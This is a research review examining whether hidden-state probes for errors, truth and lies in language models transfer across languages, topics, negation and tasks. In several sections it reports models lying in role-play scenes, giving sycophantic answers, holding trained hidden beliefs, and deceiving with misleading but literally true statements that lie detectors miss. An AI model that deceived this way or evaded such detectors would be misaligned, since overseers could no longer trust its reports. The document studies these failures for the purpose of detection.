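A detector trained on a model's errors in English would be especially useful if it also worked in languages with fewer labelled examples. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether one would carry over to Arabic. It used TruthfulQA in English and in an Arabic translation, so the questions were the same in both languages. Six models answered each question, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. Its labels matched those of a bilingual human annotator on 91% of a sample of 180 answers.

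The detector is a small neural network. Its inputs include how much the hidden state changes from one sampled layer to the next, similar measurements for attention (the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones), and summaries of the token probabilities, but not the raw hidden states. The results therefore concern how hidden states change across layers and do not test whether a probe direction is the same in both languages.

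The table shows AUROCs, averaged over six training runs.

| Model | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
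| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Alansari and colleagues write that changing the language lowers performance for every model, but Phi-4-mini is nearly an exception because its English detector does as well on Arabic answers as its Arabic detector does. SILMA's detectors score below 0.5 when transferred in either direction between the two languages. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the six models, loses less than most from English to Arabic and an intermediate amount from Arabic to English.

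Detectors transfer worst from English to Arabic on ALLaM and SILMA, the two models built with a focus on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which may have left the two languages less closely aligned inside each model. Six models that also differ in size and design are too few to confirm this explanation.

Token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic. To help the detectors transfer, Alansari and colleagues rescaled each input within each language so that it had the same distribution in both. This requires a batch of answers in the new language, but no labels. Because the rescaling removes differences in each input's overall level and spread, the remaining losses in performance probably occur because some inputs relate to errors differently in the two languages.

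They also changed the subject matter without changing the language. HalluScore is a separate set of Arabic questions that covers topics missing from TruthfulQA, such as Arab culture, religion and mathematical reasoning. Averaged over the six models, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA scored 0.70 on HalluScore, slightly higher than the 0.68 for detectors trained on HalluScore itself. Detectors trained on HalluScore scored 0.68 on Arabic TruthfulQA, compared with 0.75 for detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA.

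Alansari and colleagues suggest that HalluScore makes worse training data because it is the noisier of the two. A simpler reason may be that it has too few correct answers. Phi-4-mini's HalluScore detector had an F1 of 97.77% in every run, which is what it would score by labelling every answer incorrect if about 96% of them were. That would leave about nine correct answers in the test set of 206 and fewer than thirty in the training set of 621, too few to train a reliable detector or to measure its AUROC reliably.

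### Features that survive a change of language

Alansari and colleagues conclude that features from hidden states are the most informative and transferable. Their comparison supports this for the two Arabic datasets, where hidden-state features averaged 0.65 after transfer, compared with 0.61 for probability features and 0.58 for attention features. The conclusion does not hold across languages. The table gives averages over the models and both languages on TruthfulQA, and the last column leaves out SILMA.

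| Inputs to the detector | Same language | Other language | Other language, without SILMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state changes | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Attention changes | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Hidden-state features are the best single feature group when a detector is tested in the language it was trained on, but the worst when it is tested in the other language. Adding them to attention and probability features raises the average score within a language from 0.71 to 0.73 but lowers it across languages from 0.64 to 0.61.

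Most of this reversal comes from one model, SILMA, where detectors trained on English scored 0.32 on Arabic using only hidden-state features and 0.71 using only attention features. Without SILMA, attention and hidden-state features transfer about equally well, and the full feature set works best. Attention features may protect against a severe failure in some models, but these results give little reason to prefer them in general.

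### Long reasoning and the mix of failures

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, called traces, before they answer. A model's final answer can be wrong because it cannot solve the problem at all, because it made one bad step in an otherwise promising attempt, or because it was unlucky on a problem it could easily have got right. Standard correctness labels mark all three cases simply as wrong, although a probe may respond to them differently.

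Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points along each wrong trace, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They called the trace a near miss if the model still had more than a 10% chance of success at or after every point they tested. If the chance fell to 10% or less partway through and stayed there, they attributed the failure to the step where it fell. If the chance was that low from the start, they called the trace a capability gap.

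They then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, slightly above the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used only features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked. A wrong answer counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 47% of the near misses and 81% of the traces that one step had ruined. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%.

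Part of this difference reflects other properties of the traces. After adjusting for the chance of success at the start, trace length, answer position and problem difficulty, Subhnil and colleagues still found a gap of 12.5 percentage points between ruined traces and near misses in the larger model. In the smaller model, the gap was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

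Such differences could make transfer look worse than it is. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe fails to detect 47% of near misses and 81% of ruined traces. Suppose, as an invented example, that the wrong answers in one dataset are 80% near misses and 20% ruined traces, and that the shares are reversed in another. The probe would miss 0.8 × 47% + 0.2 × 81% ≈ 54% of the errors in the first dataset and about 74% in the second, even though neither the probe nor the signal it reads for each type of failure had changed.

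A new mix of failures can also change AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff. If failures of type k make up a share wₖ of the wrong answers, and Aₖ is the AUROC for separating correct answers from failures of that type, then

AUROC = Σ wₖAₖ.

This follows from the definition, because picking a random wrong answer is the same as picking a type with probability wₖ and then a random answer of that type. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 for near misses and 0.70 for ruined traces would have an overall AUROC of 0.86 in the first dataset and 0.74 in the second.

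The formula is a weighted average, which cannot fall below its smallest component, so a detector that does better than chance on every type of failure will score above 0.5 on any mix of them. A change in the mix could turn a good score into a mediocre one, but it could not lower the score of SILMA's detectors to 0.43 after a change of language unless they already did worse than chance on some type of failure.

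It is not known whether this explains any of the losses in published transfer tests. Subhnil and colleagues used only mathematics problems, so their results do not show that the mix of error types differs enough between tasks to matter, or that a probe keeps the same AUROC for each type on a new task. The premise that some errors are easier to detect does have support, since CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes in every layer detected unsupported additions to a source more easily than contradictions of it. To test the explanation, researchers could label the error types in both the source and target datasets, then compare the AUROC for each type before and after transfer. If those scores stayed the same while the overall AUROC fell, the change in mix would be responsible.

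Which types of failure a probe misses also depends on how it was trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on hidden states from the same layers, labelling wrong traces with the success rates of the restarted attempts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the original probe scored a ruined trace higher than a near miss in 76% of pairs, and the second probe did so in 40%. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only cause of this gap. Still, two detectors that use the same hidden states could respond differently to the same change in the mix of failures.

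### Scores before and after transfer

The table lists the transfer results. "Before" is the detector's score on new examples of the kind it was trained on, "after" is its score on the target, and the last column is the score of a detector trained on the target.

Scores are comparable only within a row, or between rows with the same metric, model and target. For example, an F1 of 0.71 on restaurant descriptions is no better than guessing, but an AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance. The *CrossHallu* rows are averages over six models whose scores differ widely.

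| Source of the results | Trained on | Tested on | Metric | Before | After | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-13b | Planted errors, summaries | Natural errors, summaries | F1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Planted errors, dialogue | Natural errors, dialogue | F1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| | Planted errors, restaurants | Natural errors, restaurants | F1 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
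| | Natural errors, summaries | Planted errors, summaries | F1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| | Natural errors, dialogue | Planted errors, dialogue | F1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | Natural errors, restaurants | Planted errors, restaurants | F1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Llama 2-7b | Artificial statements | Plausible artificial statements | Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
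| *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, OPT-6.7b | Artificial statements | Generated continuations | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.64 | – |
| | Artificial statements | Generated trivia answers | Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| *CrossHallu*, mean of six models | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| | Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
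| | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| | HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| | English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| | HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

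## Controlled tests with true and false statements

Researchers who write their own test sentences can change the topic, wording or truth of a statement separately. Adding "not" to "The city of Bhopal is in India" makes it false without changing its topic. Replacing India with Japan also makes it false and keeps the grammar the same.

Ready-made sentences also let researchers use only facts that the model almost certainly learned in training. Marks and Tegmark limited their main datasets to simple, uncontroversial statements for this reason. If a probe fails on such statements, it is unlikely to be because the model lacks the facts.

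The main drawback is that the model did not write the sentences, so the false ones are not its own errors. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a further problem with the labels. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth they can settle, and among those sentences truth coincides with many other properties. A probe could score well by detecting sentences that are true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or true and free of negation. The effect of negation is easy to test, and it started a dispute about whether probes detect truth at all.

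### Sentences with "not"

In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that a small neural network could classify statements as true or false from the hidden states of OPT-6.7b. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, chemical elements and companies, and very few contained a negation.

Two months later, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30b, a larger model, and added a dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated statements from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of probes at three late layers.

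| Tested on | Trained on | Last layer | 4th from last | 8th from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Negated facts | Other topics | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Negated facts | All topics and negated company statements | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Companies | Other topics | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Negated company statements | Other topics | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
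| Negated company statements | All topics and negated facts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

To score 0.37, the probe must have labeled more false sentences than true ones as true. A badly placed cutoff cannot explain this. About half the sentences in each negated set are true, so a probe that ranked the true ones above the false ones would get about half right even with the worst cutoff, which would give every sentence the same label.

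Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general settings. They were surprised that retraining helped so little, since the new training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence. However, the probes they retrained for negated facts were trained on more than 16,000 affirmative sentences and only 550 negated ones, about 3% of the total. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would likely have produced better probes.

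They had no more success with contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 and that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe whose scores for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1 without both being 0.5. For each pair, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe can meet this goal perfectly by giving every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0, even though these scores contain no information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes came close to this. At the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and their accuracy was 0.55. Normalising the hidden states was supposed to hide the grammatical difference, but the probes still separated the sentences this way.

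### Training on opposites

Marks and Tegmark responded in October 2023 with tests on LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted the hidden states at the end of each sentence and looked at the direction along which true and false statements separated. For statements about cities and their negations, these directions were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, perpendicular some layers later, and aligned in still later layers. The number comparisons that separated in opposite directions in this model separated in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

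Marks and Tegmark suggest that the models represent at least two relevant features. One could be truth, and the other something like a close association between words, as between "Beijing" and "China". Association correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones, so training a probe only on affirmative sentences does not favor truth over association.

If this is right, training on statements together with their opposites should improve transfer, because association then no longer predicts the label. Transfer did improve in two cases. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements raised average accuracy on other datasets that look nothing like either. Adding negated city statements to affirmative ones also helped, but this is weaker evidence because the gain was mostly on negated translations, which also contain the word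 "not".

Transfer was better in the two larger models than in the smallest. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both number comparisons classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly with every training method Marks and Tegmark used. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a general trend, and transfer can also fail in a large model. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed to transfer in a 33-billion-parameter model, though their probes and training data also differed.

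To check whether the probes were just measuring how probable the text was, Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. This probe worked on Spanish translations, where the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative, as it is for negated translations (−0.89). Truth probes that transfer to such datasets must therefore use something besides probability.

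Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it statements about the meaning of Spanish words, followed by "This statement is:", and added the probe direction to the hidden states of false ones. They then measured the shift in the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85, while the logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 despite being a poor truth detector on other data, so a direction can influence what the model says about one dataset without tracking truth in general.

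### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into a formula that accounts for the failure on negated sentences. They approximate the hidden state h of a sentence as

h ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·s·f.

Here μ is the average hidden state of the dataset, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. The vector f points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

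In affirmative sentences, the truth-related part of the hidden state is τ(g + f). A probe trained only on such sentences has no way to separate g from f, so it learns their sum. Suppose that g and f are perpendicular and equally long, with g = (1, 0) and f = (0, 1). The probe direction is then (1, 1), and it gives these scores once μ is subtracted:

| Sentence | True? | h − μ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
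| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The probe separates the affirmative sentences and cannot tell the negated ones apart. In general, its score for a true negated sentence is

(g + f)·(g − f) = |g|² − |f|²,

and its score for a false one is the negative of this. Only the lengths of the two vectors matter. If f is longer than g, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones, which would produce accuracies below chance like those in LLaMA-30b. With f = (0, 1.5), for example, true negated sentences score −1.25 and false ones 1.25.

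The formula also fits the plots from Marks and Tegmark. True and false affirmative sentences separate along g + f, and negated ones along g − f. These two directions are perpendicular when g and f have the same length, nearly opposite when f is much longer, and nearly the same when g is much longer. The change across layers in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model is consistent with g growing from much shorter than f to much longer.

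It also suggests why making 3% of the training sentences negated was not enough. If a share q of the training sentences are negated, and half of the negated and half of the non-negated sentences are true, the difference of means points along g + (1 − 2q)f. With equal shares, f cancels and only g remains. With 3% negated, the direction is g + 0.94f, nearly the same as with no negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann used neural networks rather than a difference of means, so the calculation is only a rough guide to their result.

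Bürger and colleagues fitted g and f to affirmative and negated statements on several topics, then tested them on a held-out topic. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while the AUROC of f was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found the same pattern in five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

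Balanced training data seems to matter more than the choice of probe here. On unseen topics, logistic regression trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences was 94.6% accurate, and the detector that Bürger and colleagues built from g was 93.9% accurate. Their detector did better on sentences joined by "and" or "or", which neither had trained on. It was also more accurate and steadier on number comparisons, scoring 98% and 99%. Logistic regression scored 90% and 92%, and its results varied by more than 10 points between random training samples.

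The hidden states contain more information about truth than g and f capture. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. City statements therefore seem to have their own truth signal in addition to the shared one, and a probe trained only on cities can pick up both. Bürger and colleagues say that the truth-related part of the hidden states has at least two dimensions, and that other types of sentence could reveal more.

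### An explanation from training text

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give one possible reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth along a line. They trained a single-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so whether the earlier statements are true helps predict the later ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions.

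This account fits ready-made sentences well, since it concerns text the model reads, but it is less informative about the model's own mistakes. If a truth direction depends on memorised facts, it may be of little use for a question whose answer the model never learned.

### Lies in role-play

Bürger and colleagues also tried their detector on lies that the model produced. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 26 short scenes, such as one where an estate agent who needs a sale is asked about pests in a house with hidden termites. Each scene had one version with a reason to lie and one without, and the model replied four times to each version.

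Bürger sorted 49 of the 208 replies as clear lies and 55 as clearly truthful. The detector, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 93.8% of these correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The direction g separated true and false replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with about 0.86 for the logistic regression direction. Most of the detector's remaining mistakes therefore came from the cutoff.

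The headline figure covers half of the replies. On 18 lies that were more ambiguous, such as an agent who admits to a minor termite issue a year ago, accuracy was 59%. A detector could also do well by noticing the reason to lie rather than the lie itself. Replies that stay honest despite that reason would help distinguish the two. The detector's accuracy on those was 82%, but there were only six.

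### Five types of truth and two harder tests

By 2024 there was good evidence that a probe could transfer across topics and negation if its training data were balanced. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried a wider range of statements on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
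- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the reply judges whether a described action is wrong

Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and Ying and colleagues took the ethical examples from an existing dataset. They placed each statement in the studied model's reply to a request such as "Please tell me a fact", although that model had not generated it.

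The probe is a logistic regression on the layer 33 hidden state, averaged over the reply's tokens. Its AUROC was above 0.95 on new examples of the type it was trained on, and it transferred well among all five types. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These scores are somewhat inflated because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe design that transferred well among these types.

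The method used to make the false statements could also have helped probes transfer between types. Gemini-3-Pro produced them by editing true statements, sometimes only by adding "not", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly". The word "not" is therefore probably more common in the false statements of four types, and a probe that relied on it in one type could do the same in another. This is less likely to explain transfer to the ethical examples, where either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" can be the right reply.

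Probes trained on the five types failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, technology and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user, such as a Stanford physics professor, who suggested an answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, whether right or wrong, which it did in only 8.5% of cases. The paired honest reply has the same question and biography, but the user suggests the model's original answer.

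In the other dataset, the user expects false statements. Ying and colleagues took true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell and put them after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement complies with this instruction, so it counts as honest, while a true statement counts as a lie.

With these reversed labels, a probe that still tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation perfectly would have an AUROC of 1. The probes scored about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. With the original labels, which count true statements as correct, the score is about 0.45. A one-sentence instruction therefore removed nearly all of the probes' ability to tell true statements from false ones.

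A probe trained on the inverted dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types. It had learned to score false statements higher than true ones, so partial transfer would produce an AUROC below 0.5. Flipping the probe's sign gives an AUROC of about 0.72.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so Ying and colleagues do not conclude from the failures that there is no shared signal.

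### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Probes fail less severely on sycophantic lies in base models, which have not undergone post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

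Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood in the hidden states, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence for this shift depends partly on the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. They used a stronger penalty for this comparison than in their main tests, and in two pairs of Qwen models the difference appeared only with that penalty. Even in the base models, the AUROC was below 0.75, which is low for a practical detector.

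### Lies and sincere errors

Much of this research calls its probes lie detectors, but detecting a lie differs from detecting an error. A lie contradicts what the model represents as true. An error contradicts the facts, and the model may represent it as true. Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The model represents as true | The model answers | Lie? | Error? |
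|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | No | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

A perfect lie detector would miss the error in the third row and flag the correct answer in the fourth. Datasets of simple facts contain few such cases, because researchers choose statements that the model is likely to know. A probe trained on them may track either the truth or what the model represents as true, and its score on similar statements can't be used to tell which. The two differ on harder questions, where models make most of their mistakes. A probe can therefore transfer well among Ying and colleagues' five types and still detect errors poorly, as probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's kind of statement did on trivia answers, with an accuracy of 0.57.

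To label a statement a lie, researchers need to know what the model represents as true, which they usually infer from its other answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answers correctly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and reports that larger models pass such checks more often.

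These methods assume that the model's view stays the same when the prompt changes. This assumption is doubtful for the sycophancy data, since a physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question. If the model revised its view, its new answer would be sincere and a lie detector should not flag it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) studies a related effect by placing affirmed or negated premises before a statement and checking whether a probe's judgments of the statement remain coherent.

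*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tried to get more reliable labels by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verifying these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Across 31 other models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors of prompted lies worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Lie detection therefore also transfers poorly, even between two sets of lies. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect error detector would not flag.

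One version of the sycophancy test bears directly on errors. Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly when asked alone. Every honest reply in that set is correct and every sycophantic one is wrong, so the labels for lying and for error agree. The probes trained on factual statements still failed, missing errors in answers that the model itself had produced after a user suggested a wrong one.

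## What the angles between probes say about transfer

If a model used one correctness signal for every task, probes trained on trivia and on arithmetic should learn nearly the same direction. Researchers can check this by comparing the two weight vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In 2025, a comparison of this kind found mostly low cosines between tasks and blamed them for poor transfer. Work from 2026 found that the cosine can be near zero even for probes that transfer almost perfectly.

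### Directions from seven datasets

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the answers of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The seven datasets covered short factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP, GSM8K). A language model judged whether each answer was correct. The main results use logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer.

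Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not between these tasks and biology or arithmetic. This broadly matches the grouping by skill that Orgad and colleagues found. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, while most other pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5.

Azizian and colleagues use "near-orthogonal" loosely, for cosines below 0.5, which correspond to angles above 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden states, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 suggests some overlap.

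They also tested whether cosine similarity predicts transfer. For each training set and target, they measured how far the transferred probe's AUROC fell below that of the target's own probe. Pairs with higher cosines tended to have smaller shortfalls, with a correlation of 0.59, so cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation. This correlation cannot establish that low similarity causes the performance drops, although they describe it as the cause. Their p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ is also too small, because it matches what 42 independent pairs would give. Seven datasets give 42 ordered pairs but only 21 different cosines, since the cosine between two probes is the same in either direction.

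Orgad and colleagues found that transfer between TriviaQA and Math worked better in one direction than in the other. The cosine between two probes has the same value both ways, so it cannot account for this difference.

### Sparse probes, sums and clusters

Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. These probes detected errors about as well as the ordinary ones. Fewer than 15% of the nonzero weights overlapped for most pairs of tasks, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

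Probes with low overlap may still use the same information. If several numbers in the hidden state carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences between training sets can determine which one it keeps. Comparing two sparse probes trained on separate halves of TriviaQA would show how much overlap to expect when the task is the same.

Azizian and colleagues also looked for the best weighted sum of the six other tasks' probe directions. It did worse than the target task's own probe, which they take as direct evidence of orthogonality. However, six directions cover very little of a 3,584-dimensional space, so random error in the probes' learned weights would put much of the target's direction outside their span even if all seven tasks shared a signal.

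They also found that adding up the seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Only opposed vectors cancel when added, so this result counts against strongly opposed directions but is compatible with perpendicular or aligned ones. In their view, overlapping directions would have interfered with each other, but vectors that point in similar directions reinforce each other when added.

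Finally, their plots of the hidden states show a separate cluster for most tasks, with a much smaller difference between right and wrong answers. This does not rule out a shared direction either. Shifting all of a task's hidden states by the same vector changes every probe score for that task by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### Low cosines within one task

To interpret a low cosine between probes for different tasks, it helps to know how similar two probes are when they learn the same task from different examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025) made this comparison for toxic language, not correctness, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained ten probes on Gemma-3-1B, each with a different set of 500 examples from the same source. The average cosine between the probes was only 0.25, with individual values from about 0.17 to 0.33.

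Random error in the weights can produce cosines this low. Suppose that each probe's weight vector is a shared signal plus its own random error, and that the error is k times as long as the signal. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the signal, so the cosine between two probes is about

1 / (1 + k²).

A cosine of 0.25 corresponds to k ≈ 1.7. Two probes could have exactly the same signal and still look nearly perpendicular.

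Errors of this size cannot explain all of Azizian and colleagues' results, since the cosine between two of their probes was above 0.7. Their other probes may have been noisier, and the error probably varies with the amount of data, the penalty on the weights and the model. A fair test would compare the cosine between probes for different tasks with the cosine between two probes for the same task, all trained on equally large samples.

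Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report even lower cosines in *Correctness Is a Direction*, which covers five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed each direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers supplied with the questions. The three datasets were ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology from the exam collection MMLU, and TruthfulQA. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They conclude that models store different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces, and that this explains when directions transfer.

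Their own transfer results fit this account only in part. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the ARC and biology directions was below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the ARC direction, rather than by highest average log probability, raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 24.3 points on ARC itself. The TruthfulQA results fit better, since the ARC direction raised accuracy there by 4.8 points, compared with 41.5 for TruthfulQA's own direction.

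Biology's own direction gave no gain in this model. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small MMLU training sets, with only 10 to 30 examples per subject. A noisy biology direction would also have a low cosine with the ARC direction, even if the two tasks shared a signal.

### Weighting the cosine by the data

Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine is the wrong measure because it treats every dimension of the hidden state equally. Hidden states in their 70-billion-parameter Llama model have 8,192 dimensions, but the data effectively vary along fewer than 200. Weights on the remaining dimensions barely affect a probe's scores, so two probes can differ widely there and still rank answers similarly.

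Their alternative is Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. It contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair of dimensions. The quantity uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole formula is the correlation between those scores on the test data. It asks whether two probes score answers alike, whatever their weights look like.

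Take hidden states with two uncorrelated numbers, and probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

(1·1 + 3·(−3)) / (√10 · √10) = −8/10 = −0.8,

so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is

(100·1·1 + 1·3·(−3)) / (100·1² + 1·3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83.

Both probes give the same weight to the first number, which varies so much more than the second that it determines most of each score. If the two variances were swapped in another dataset, the weighted cosine of the same probes would be −899/901, or almost −1. Because the measure depends on the test data, it can differ between the two directions of transfer.

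Ying and colleagues took pairs of their truth and lying datasets and computed both measures between the probes trained on each. For the weighted cosine, they used the covariance of the data on which they tested the transferred probe. A linear fit predicting that probe's AUROC from the weighted cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero both for a probe that transferred from definitional to empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99 and for one that transferred from sycophantic lies to definitional statements with an AUROC of 0.60.

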